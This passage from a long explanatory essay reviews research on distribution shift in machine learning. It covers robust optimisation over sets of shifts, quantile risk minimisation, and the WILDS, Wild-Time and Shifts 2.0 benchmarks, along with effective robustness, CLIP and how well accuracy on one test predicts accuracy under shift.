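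They tried this on computer-generated faces, with a classifier that predicted gender. Attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick followed a known causal graph with 31 adjustable parameters. The limit on the overall size of a shift allowed one log-odds to move by 2, or all 31 to move by about 0.36 each. Over 100 simulated test sets, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with reweighted data took about 200 times as long and found weaker shifts, which lowered accuracy to 88.9% on average. It also overestimated their effect, predicting an accuracy of 82.1%.

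The worst shift was described in terms that let a developer judge whether it was likely. In a typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, while fewer young women wore lipstick. This suggests that the classifier relied on both attributes. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. The loss still depended heavily on the size of the shift, and with a limit four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

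The method requires knowing which factors can change and by how much, and having data that records those factors. If nobody recorded street lighting, the set of shifts can't include darker roads. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles changes in an image's attributes but doesn't readily extend to changes in how images look when the attributes stay the same.

### A probability distribution over shifts

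All these sets treat a shift as either possible or impossible, and the worst possible one determines the result however unlikely it is. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume instead that domains come from a probability distribution of their own. They ask for a risk t that the model stays below with probability α:

Pr[R_d(f) ≤ t] ≥ α

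Here R_d(f) is the model's risk in a randomly drawn domain d. For the detector, a domain might be one customer's site. If sites differ only in their share of night images, and that share is at most 40% at 95% of sites, the error is at most 9.2% at those sites. A site that operates only at night can be among the other 5% without changing this bound.

One can describe expected shifts by the distribution of error rates across sites, without naming the factors behind them in advance. Each site's error rate reflects the combined effect of darkness, rain and camera height. Eastwood and colleagues estimate this distribution from the training domains and smooth it so that it extends slightly beyond the worst error rate observed. They then train the model to lower a chosen quantile of the distribution.

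One test used photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. With ordinary training, the loss at the 90th percentile of test cameras was 2.73. Training to minimize the 90th-percentile loss (α = 0.9) lowered it to 1.81 and the average loss from 1.31 to 0.98. Group DRO, which trains for the worst camera, had a loss of 3.36 at the same percentile.

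The method needs many domains, drawn the same way as the future ones. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a detector meets its limit at 95% of sites or more. This takes at least 59 randomly chosen sites, even if the detector meets the limit at every one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The 48 test cameras would not be enough. Eastwood and colleagues also suspect that the test cameras were not drawn like the training ones, since the benchmark's test domains tend to be harder. A developer who tests only with friendly early customers also has a sample that was not drawn like the future sites.

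The detector can perform arbitrarily badly at the remaining 5% of sites, and people will work at those sites too. If a company installs the detector at ten independent sites, each with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will exceed it. That risk may be acceptable for counting deer, but the assurance is weak for a detector that has to stop a vehicle.

### Generic balls and real tabular shifts

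Researchers can use tabular data, such as census or medical records arranged in rows and columns, to test whether generic balls help. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that such data are widely used for credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but researchers had paid little attention to how the data shift.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 learning methods on five datasets from the US census and traffic records, using more than 86,000 model configurations. They found 169 pairs of training and deployment distributions where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, over half of the fall came from concept shift, a change in the correct answers for the same inputs.

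Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the reason. A photograph usually contains most of what one needs to label it, but a row of census data leaves out a lot about a person's life. A model that predicted whether Californians earned more than $50,000 was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues guessed that command of English might matter differently in the two places, and when they added a column for it, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The same column didn't significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so a column that helps with one shift may not help with another.

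The robust methods, most of which used generic sets around P, did well in three of seven selected shifts and poorly in the others. Their results depended heavily on how they were configured. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven, though they lost about as much accuracy as other methods between training and deployment. The comparison is not entirely fair to the robust methods, because Liu and colleagues built them on neural networks, and trees tend to do better on tabular data. Still, the results give little reason to expect much from a generic set around P.

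A ball over the joint distribution contains some concept shifts, but the one that is worst for the model determines the training, and it may have little to do with how incomes in Puerto Rico differ from those in California. The robust methods improved markedly when Liu and colleagues used data from Puerto Rico to choose the configuration, and this small amount of information about the real shift helped them more than the ball alone had.

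In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between US states, using a language model to turn each row of data into a list of numbers for a small neural network. Further training on 32 labelled examples from the new state helped most where the shift was worst. For predicting public health insurance, it improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest cases. The result supports collecting a few labelled examples early in a deployment, since no choice of shift set can supply them.

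### Checking a set that may be too small

The main objection to this approach is that the analyst chooses the set of shifts and may make it too small. A developer may leave out a difficult shift to get a better figure, or may not think of it. Thams and colleagues warn that the result is then too optimistic and can create false confidence. Outsiders sometimes limit the developer's choice by writing operating conditions into laws or engineering standards, but they can overlook relevant conditions too.

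I think the objection is a reason to prefer sets that people can argue about.

A road-safety engineer can dispute a limit of 40% night images or ask why the set leaves out unlit roads, but nobody can judge from experience whether a chi-squared radius of 1.0 is too small.

A developer can partly check the set against past shifts by writing it down using only data from before some date, then seeing whether the later data fall inside it. Most tables allow this. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) attributes to the TabReD benchmark the view that all tabular data are tied to time and that researchers should split them by date. The same test works with places, by leaving out one site at a time. If the night share at a past site reached 55%, the limit of 40% was too low.

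Even if every named factor stayed within its limits, something else may have changed. The developer can check this by comparing the error predicted from the set for a past shift with the error that occurred. Suppose the detector's error was 17.2% at a site where 40% of the images were taken at night. The larger share of night images explains 5.4 points of the 13.4-point rise from 3.8%. The other 8 points come from something the set doesn't include, in this case the unlit roads.

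*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a general version of this calculation, which Liu and colleagues used for their census data. It compares the model's performance under P and Q on inputs that are common in both. Any difference on these inputs must come from concept shift, and the rest of the drop in performance comes from the change in inputs. Liu and colleagues then found that the people for whom the answers changed most between California and Puerto Rico were mainly college graduates in management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from such a group improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. The method can't judge inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions.

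One can also derive the set from past shifts. Shen and colleagues train a linear model on several environments and penalise it for doing worse in the others than in the one where its loss is smallest. The resulting set extends furthest in the directions in which the environments differed, and the strength of the penalty determines how far. This leaves less to the analyst's discretion, but someone still has to choose the penalty strength and the environments. The set is also based only on differences that have already been observed. If the night share has stayed between 8% and 15% at every site so far, the data won't show that a customer in northern Norway will need a model that can handle a much higher share in December.

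## Benchmarks built from shifts that occur in practice

The third premise is that developers can test models on the shifts they expect. They need labelled examples from a real shifted distribution, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups assembled public benchmarks from such examples. The best known is WILDS, a collection of ten datasets.

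### What makes a test shift realistic

Koh and colleagues set three criteria for including a dataset in WILDS. First, the shift had to lower performance substantially. Second, the training-test split and the performance measure had to reflect a real use of the model, which they determined with experts in each field. Third, the training data had to give a model some chance of learning to handle the shift, which they call "potential leverage". In practice, this meant using training examples from several domains, each labelled with its domain. For example, a model trained on slides from three hospitals might learn that colours vary between hospitals while tumours keep their shape.

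They judge realism separately for the data, the task and the shift. Data are realistic if people could collect them where the model would be used. Images from the newest scanners are therefore realistic for a well-equipped hospital, but perhaps not for a clinic with older machines. Tasks can be more or less realistic. For example, ecologists may want to know how many individual animals live in an area, and naming the species in each photograph doesn't give them that number but is still useful.

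A shift is realistic if someone might plausibly train on one distribution and deploy on the other. Koh and colleagues give the counterexample of a pedestrian classifier trained only on daytime photographs and tested only at night. People drive at night, but any reasonable training set would include night photographs. The shift in the earlier detector example is more realistic, because night images are present in training but become more common in use.

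Many older benchmarks fail this last test. Some alter real photographs artificially, as ImageNet-C does by adding noise and blur. Others train a model on cartoons and test it on photographs. These benchmarks are still useful for isolating a single cause. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how things will move, keeps some of that control while using only existing data. One function describes each recorded scenario by some characteristic, and a second selects which scenarios to hold out for testing. The format and quality of the data stay the same, and choosing a new characteristic creates a new test without new recordings. The method doesn't show whether a deployed model will meet the held-out scenarios.

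### Tumours, animals and toxic comments

The tumour dataset in WILDS contains about 450,000 small images, cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The model has to tell whether the centre of each image contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data researchers use to choose between versions of the model, and the fifth supplies the test data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue to make cells visible.

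A standard network was right on 93.2% of held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of images from the test hospital. The size of this drop depends on several choices as well as on the change of hospital. The held-out images came from the same slides as the training images, so the 93.2% doesn't measure how well the network would do on new patients, even at the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues also chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. The network scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, which may be a better guide to how it would do at an ordinary new hospital, though the figure is slightly inflated because they kept the version of the network that did best there.

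Results at the test hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over ten runs that differed only in their random elements. Some runs produced networks that did well everywhere, but developers couldn't reliably identify them from the training and validation data. Developers therefore have to test the model they will deploy, since a good result from an earlier run may not apply to it.

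The animal dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras around the world. The model has to assign each photograph to one of 182 classes, including "empty". Lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the mix of species vary from place to place, which probably encourages a model to associate particular species with particular backgrounds. Eastwood and colleagues tested their quantile method on this dataset.

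A standard network correctly classified 75.7% of new photographs from the training cameras and 71.6% of photographs from new cameras. A model can have high accuracy and still miss most rare animals, because about a third of the photographs are empty and a few common species account for many of the rest.

The main measure for this dataset is therefore the macro F1 score. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of that species' photographs that the model finds. The macro score averages F1 over all species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. Conservationists often care most about the rare species. The macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

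The third dataset has about 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers labeled each comment as toxic or not and recorded which, if any, of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Splitting by label matters because a model could have the same overall accuracy for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse about the other.

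A standard language model was right on 92.2% of all test comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Training and test comments come from the same commenting platform and cover the same eight identities, so this is a test of subpopulation shift. The groups are based on whom a comment mentions, so the scores don't measure how well the model handles comments written by people with those identities.

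### Separating the shift from a harder test

A model can do worse in deployment simply because the cases there are harder. Let f_P be a model trained on P, and let f_Q be a model trained in the same way on equally many examples from Q. The rise in error from training to deployment splits into two parts:

R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P) = [R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f_Q) − R_P(f_P)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same deployment data, so it measures the performance lost to the shift. The second is the gap that would remain even if the developer had trained on Q from the start, and it reflects the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. Papers commonly compare f_P's scores on P and Q, which gives the sum of the two.

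Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset for finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. A network trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from other continents, a fall of 25.9 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count anywhere. They then trained a second network on a set of the same size that included half of the test images, and tested it on the other half. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the original network on the same images. By this measure, the shift accounted for 13.7 points, about half of the apparent fall.

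They used a mixture because they rarely had enough labelled data from Q to train f_Q properly. A network trained on the mixture has to fit both distributions, and may do worse on Q than one trained only for Q. The 13.7 points may therefore be an underestimate.

They did a similar check on the tumour data, adding one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set. On the other nine slides, accuracy was 82.9% with the extra slide and 71.0% without it. So the shift accounts for at least about 12 points of the gap, though this estimate is uncertain because accuracy varied widely between runs. The rest of the gap could be because that hospital's images are harder, or because one slide is too little to learn from.

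Sometimes a model does worse on one group entirely because that group is harder to predict. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They set the threshold of a simple model so that it found 60% of the weapons. Among the people it flagged, 36% of White pedestrians had a weapon, but only about 13% of Black pedestrians did. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians made no real difference. Black and Hispanic pedestrians already made up more than 90% of the data, so a shortage of examples did not cause the gap. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the stops, suggest that biased policing may have made the records for some groups noisier.

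For the animal photographs, they compared scores on P and Q directly. They had assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so neither set should be systematically harder. With a few dozen test cameras, though, one set can still be harder by chance. The same network scored 71.6% on the 48 test cameras and 62.7% on a separate set of 32 new cameras, partly because the 32-camera set had fewer empty photographs.

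The toxicity gap is the hardest to interpret because it compares one group with the average. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a separate model for comparison. Raters may also disagree more about comments that mention some groups, and no training method would remove the errors this causes.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model mostly cares about R_Q(f_P), whatever its cause. The split matters when that error is too high and someone has to reduce it. If the shift caused the error, data from the new hospital or a more robust training method could help. If the cases are harder, the model may need information it doesn't have, such as another kind of scan.

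### Attempts to close the gaps

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use each example's recorded domain. CORAL penalises a network when its internal features have different averages and correlations in different domains. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO is the method from the waterbird experiment, here with domains as the groups.

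The table gives the results for all ten datasets. The comparison score comes from the best check possible with the available data, so it controls for difficulty in only some rows. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Ordinary training under the shift | Best of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
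| Tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Heads of wheat | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments | Focus on one group | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites | Years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
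| Wealth from satellites | Countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Star ratings of products | Reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

On eight of the ten datasets, none of the methods tested beat ordinary training. (The wheat comparison covers only group DRO and uses a slightly different test set, on which ordinary training scored 51.2.) CORAL's advantage on the animal photographs was small. On the tumour images, CORAL did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital but almost 11 points worse at the fifth, so a method that seems to help at one new site can do harm at another.

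Toxic comments are the clear exception, but most of the improvement came from balancing the training data, not from a robustness method. Most comments are harmless, so ordinary training includes few toxic ones. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Group DRO reached 70.0%, but the 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between runs. A model trained with a closely related version of group DRO still wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people.

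The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because Koh and colleagues chose most settings to suit it and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the strength of the penalties. But an earlier benchmark, DomainBed, gave a similar result. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), carefully implemented ordinary training could match or beat many of the specialised methods on that benchmark.

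Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found that minor changes to the training settings raised the baseline's scores by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images of land use. A new method can therefore appear more robust only because its inventors tuned the training better. Such tuning is hard to do well on the animal photographs, where the same study found that scores on the validation cameras only weakly predicted scores on the test cameras.

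Methods built for a known shift have done better. For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that artificially varied the stain colours during training and closed the gap on a variant of the dataset. They kept such methods in a separate competition to compare general ones. A hospital has no reason to make that separation, and it should use a stain-specific method that works if it knows that staining is the problem.

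These scores come from fairly small networks from around 2020, including one trained from scratch on the tumour images, so we can't use them to determine how large a gap a current model would have. The Stanford AI Lab reported in July 2021 that a newer method called Fish, which encourages training updates from different domains to change the network's parameters in the same direction, already led the public rankings on several of the datasets.

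More recent work often starts from a broadly pretrained model. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) adapts several versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to the animal and land-use datasets, and reports that a penalty during adaptation improves robustness to changes of place and time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how well a model will perform on shifted data, and takes six of its 29 datasets from WILDS. Earlier tests of these methods mostly used artificial corruptions and changes of style, so *ODP-Bench* adds variety with shifts between camera locations and demographic groups. Researchers now use WILDS to study new questions as well as to compete for the best score.

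### Real shifts that did little harm

All ten WILDS datasets show a large performance gap because Koh and colleagues admitted only datasets that did. This suits their purpose, since developing a remedy requires data on which models do worse, but it means the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often realistic shifts do harm. Their appendix describes several real shifts that they left out because performance hardly fell.

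One used photographs from cars to test whether a model could tell which of nine things, such as buses and traffic lights, were in view. A model trained on photographs from daytime and other times scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on photographs taken outside daytime. A model trained in New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. The same change in lighting can harm performance on other tasks. Earlier studies had found that models do worse at night when they have to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Koh and colleagues suggest that it's easier to recognise tail lights than to draw an accurate box around a dark car.

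These driving results don't control for difficulty. The photographs taken outside daytime may be easier for this task, which could hide some harm from the shift. The evidence from product reviews is stronger because Koh and colleagues controlled for difficulty there. They trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on the later years outperformed it by at most 1.1 points in any year. For Yelp reviews, the largest such difference was 3.1 points.

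Changes of product category had mixed effects. A model trained on reviews of books, films, kitchen goods and electronics scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. The difference was only 2 points for pet supplies, and many other categories showed little or none. Some of the comparison models had much less training data, though, so these comparisons could have missed real losses in accuracy. Training on four categories instead of one, with the same total number of reviews, modestly improved accuracy on most new categories. This supports collecting varied data even when nobody knows which category will come next.

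Chance can look like a shift, as it does in the Yelp data. Average accuracy was 71.5%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was only 56.0%. Each reviewer had just 25 test reviews, so even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. Chance can therefore explain most of the gap. It probably also explains part of the 18-point gap for Amazon reviewers in the table.

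Koh and colleagues left out some data for other reasons. They excluded the police stops because the shift didn't explain the disparities, and a dataset on how proteins bind to DNA partly because training was unstable and the difficulty varied too much between cell types. These exclusions aren't evidence that shifts are harmless.

To estimate how often realistic shifts do harm, someone would have to choose a sample of deployments before seeing any results and then report the results for all of them. A developer can do this on a small scale by testing at every site where labelled data exist, including sites where nobody expects trouble.

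Testing one shift at a time can miss harm. On satellite images of land use, differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues also tested on later years. A model could be about equally accurate in every region on old images, and keep its average accuracy on newer ones, yet still fail in one region a few years later.

### Change over time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from shifts that occur over the years. Its six tasks are to predict gender from American yearbook portraits, land use from satellite images, a news category from a headline, a research field from a paper's title, and both death in hospital and readmission from a patient's medical codes. In the main test, a model learns from the years before a given date and is tested on the years after it.

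Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% on the yearbook portraits, where the training data stopped at 1970, but only from 58.1% to 54.1% on land use. The abstract of Yao and colleagues' paper gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the main results average about 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. These figures compare different years, so they don't fully separate the effect of the shift from a change in difficulty, although Yao and colleagues also ran tests that trained on both periods.

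Model performance doesn't always decline steadily over time. Models did better on yearbook portraits from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86, even though the later portraits were further from the training data. The correct label for similar inputs can also change. Papers on attacking neural networks once belonged mostly to computer security and later became common in machine learning, so the same words in a title came to indicate a different field.

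None of the 13 training methods was consistently better than ordinary training. Training in chronological order, ending with the most recent years, raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on land use from 54.1% to about 44.3%. The benefit of favouring recent data therefore needs checking on each task. A second test in the benchmark updates the model at every time step and scores it on the next few, which is closer to how companies maintain their models. It mostly led to the same conclusions.

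Wild-Time also has a selection effect, because Yao and colleagues left out one task where the shift did little harm and another where it came suddenly. In the first, a rainfall task, a model trained on earlier months scored 46.1% on later ones, close to the 47.6% it reached when training included all months. In the second, on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.36, with the sudden change coming in 2017. They wanted gradual changes from which a model might learn a trend, but a developer can't exclude sudden changes from deployment.

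### Models that signal when they may be wrong

A model that can't cope with a shift may still be safe to use if it flags doubtful answers for a person to check. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) scores accuracy and uncertainty together, on the premise that no model can be robust to every shift.

They rank a model's answers from most to least uncertain and replace them one at a time with the correct answers, as if an expert were taking over the doubtful cases. After each replacement they record the average error that remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.

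Suppose a model gets two cases out of ten wrong, and an expert replaces its predictions with correct answers one at a time, starting with the least certain. If the mistakes are in the two least certain cases, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0, and its average over the ten steps before the last replacement is 0.03. If they are in the two most certain cases, the error stays at 0.2 until the ninth replacement, and the average is 0.19. A model with four mistakes, all in its least certain cases, averages 0.10. It makes twice as many errors as the overconfident model, but it may be safer if an expert is available.

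One of their tasks is to mark the damage from multiple sclerosis in brain scans. The models were trained on 33 scans from four locations, and the final test used 74 scans from Lausanne, where the scanner and the people marking the damage were different. The best system combines the outputs of five networks. Its score for overlap with the experts' markings fell from 71.4% to 59.5%, and its combined score for error and uncertainty worsened from 0.63 to 2.88, so the uncertainty estimates didn't make up for the loss of accuracy.

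A model's uncertainty estimates can become more useful even as its predictions become less accurate. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run a network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. On the Lausanne scans, this lowered the overlap score from 54.4% to 50.1% but improved the combined score from 9.71 to 7.89 (lower is better).

The combined score assumes that an expert will correct every case the model hands over. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens in a clinic, and that nobody knows how best to show a doctor the uncertainty of each point in a scan. Koh and colleagues also cite a finding that classifiers allowed to abstain can do even worse on minority groups, apparently because their confidence is less reliable there.

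*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests models that give a set of possible answers, designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. On the WILDS comments and Amazon reviews, the sets included the correct answer at close to that rate on average, despite the shifts. This is consistent with the large gaps in the table, which concern single answers and the people or groups for whom the model does worst.

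Privacy often prevents researchers from testing on data like these brain scans. Malinin and colleagues couldn't release the Lausanne scans, so they arranged for researchers to submit packaged models to run on them. A hospital could use the same arrangement to test a developer's model on its patients' records without handing them over.

Their other task is to predict how much power a cargo ship's engine needs from the ship's speed and the weather. The real voyages used for testing had stronger winds than the training data and took place later, after marine growth on the hull had changed how the ship moved. On these voyages, a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty had a typical error of 1,916 kilowatts, compared with 2,366 for a simpler model built from explicit formulas.

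Malinin and colleagues also used a physics simulation to test combinations of conditions that ships rarely meet, such as high speed in severe weather. The neural network did worse than the simpler model on these, with a typical error of 1,458 kilowatts compared with 1,213. A developer who tested only on realistic voyages, where the neural network did better, would choose it. But a route planner may consider speeds that no captain has tried in a storm, and if the model underestimates the power needed for one of them, the planner may recommend it.

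## Whether results on one shift predict results on another

Developers often can't get data from the shift they expect. For example, a new hospital may not have released its slides, and next year's spam doesn't exist yet. They then have to judge the model on the ordinary test set, the same test set with artificial changes such as noise and blur, or public data from a different shift. The fourth premise is that tests on other shifts are poor substitutes. Researchers have checked this by running many models through many tests and seeing whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. The premise is well supported for artificial changes and for unrelated shifts. Accuracy on the ordinary test set is a better guide than one might expect, though it fails badly in some cases.

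### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. The classifiers sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. To compare them, Taori and colleagues needed a measure of robustness that didn't simply reward the more accurate models.

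They give the example of two models. Model A is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones. Model B is right on 90% and 76%. B does slightly better under the shift, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. To decide whether A is unusually robust, we need to know how a standard model with A's ordinary accuracy would do on the shifted images. Effective robustness is the difference between the two:

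ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the accuracy expected on the shifted test from a standard model that scores x on the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a curve to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any technique for robustness.

Suppose the curve gives β(80%) = 70% and β(90%) = 82%. Then A has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = 5 points, and B has 76 − 82 = −6 points. B is still the better choice for use on the shifted images, because it is right slightly more often. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training technique does anything beyond making models more accurate in general.

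A technique can raise ρ and still be useless if it lowers ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's shifted accuracy when the technique is applied. A worthwhile technique should improve both measures.

### From altered images to natural shifts

The synthetic tests included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. They also included adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a classifier fail. The natural shifts used unmodified images. One used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs whose makers followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Others used images of objects in varied scenes or frames from videos.

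Effective robustness to altered images was a poor predictor of effective robustness to natural shifts. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The comparison included 86 models built with a robustness technique, and most of those techniques gave little or no protection against the natural shifts.

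These figures average over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions were better predictors. Robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on new datasets than robustness to most other corruptions was. But training on brightened or blurred images didn't make models much more robust on those datasets, so a corruption can help predict robustness even if training on it helps little.

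Video was a partial exception. In this test, a classifier labels a frame and its close neighbours, which look almost the same to a person, and gets credit only if it labels all of them correctly. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames, like an adversarial example and its original, differ only slightly. However, the same training lowers ordinary accuracy, and the resistant models still scored lower on this test than the same type of network trained normally, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

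A clearer exception came from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on heavily distorted photographs gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this set. One model trained against adversarial examples reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions often lack the fine texture of photographs, and training on distorted images may make a network rely less on texture. So a synthetic test or technique can help with a natural shift that disturbs the same features, but researchers have to show this for each shift.

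Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5 points. Another network, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy under the shift, while a standard model with the same initial accuracy would have lost 8.6. But a different network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet and found that the amount of data changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

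Altered images are still useful for exposing a particular weakness, even though a good score on them is not evidence of robustness in general. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes a test that adds a transparent watermark to ImageNet photographs. Many models had learned to associate watermarks with the class "carton". The watermark lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for one widely used network. A developer who expects watermarked pictures now knows what to fix. Adversarial tests are also useful for security, since attackers can make adversarial images on purpose.

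### What image-text models changed

Soon afterwards, CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, achieved much larger gains. It can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's own examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that this "zero-shot" use shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

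Later work attributed the gain mainly to the training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing only the size of the dataset doesn't affect effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that learning from captions isn't enough either, because CLIP models pretrained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not robust. Those pretrained on several larger collections were robust, but lost some of that advantage when trained further on ImageNet.

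Part of CLIP's advantage comes from how effective robustness is defined. A network trained on ImageNet learns some patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which raise its score on the ordinary test but not on the shifted one. A zero-shot model hasn't learned those patterns from ImageNet, so the gap between its two scores should be smaller even if it has no special ability to handle change. CLIP's training pictures may also have included many like those in the shifted tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises this possibility for other standard benchmarks, which no longer seem hard enough because CLIP does so well on them.

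Robustness to natural shifts can also fail to carry over to artificial ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had the best effective robustness on all seven natural shifts from the earlier comparison, but did not improve on standard models under the artificial noise and blur of ImageNet-C. A developer whose cameras produce noisy images therefore can't rely on CLIP's good results on natural shifts to predict how well it will handle those images.

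### From ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy

In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new datasets very well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern much more widely, using over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on the distribution it was trained on against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

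The line is straight only when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% is about ten times as large as one from 60% to 61%. This is reasonable because the first improvement halves the number of errors.

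The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (on this scale) that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes, and the satellite, animal and tumour data come from WILDS.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
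| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
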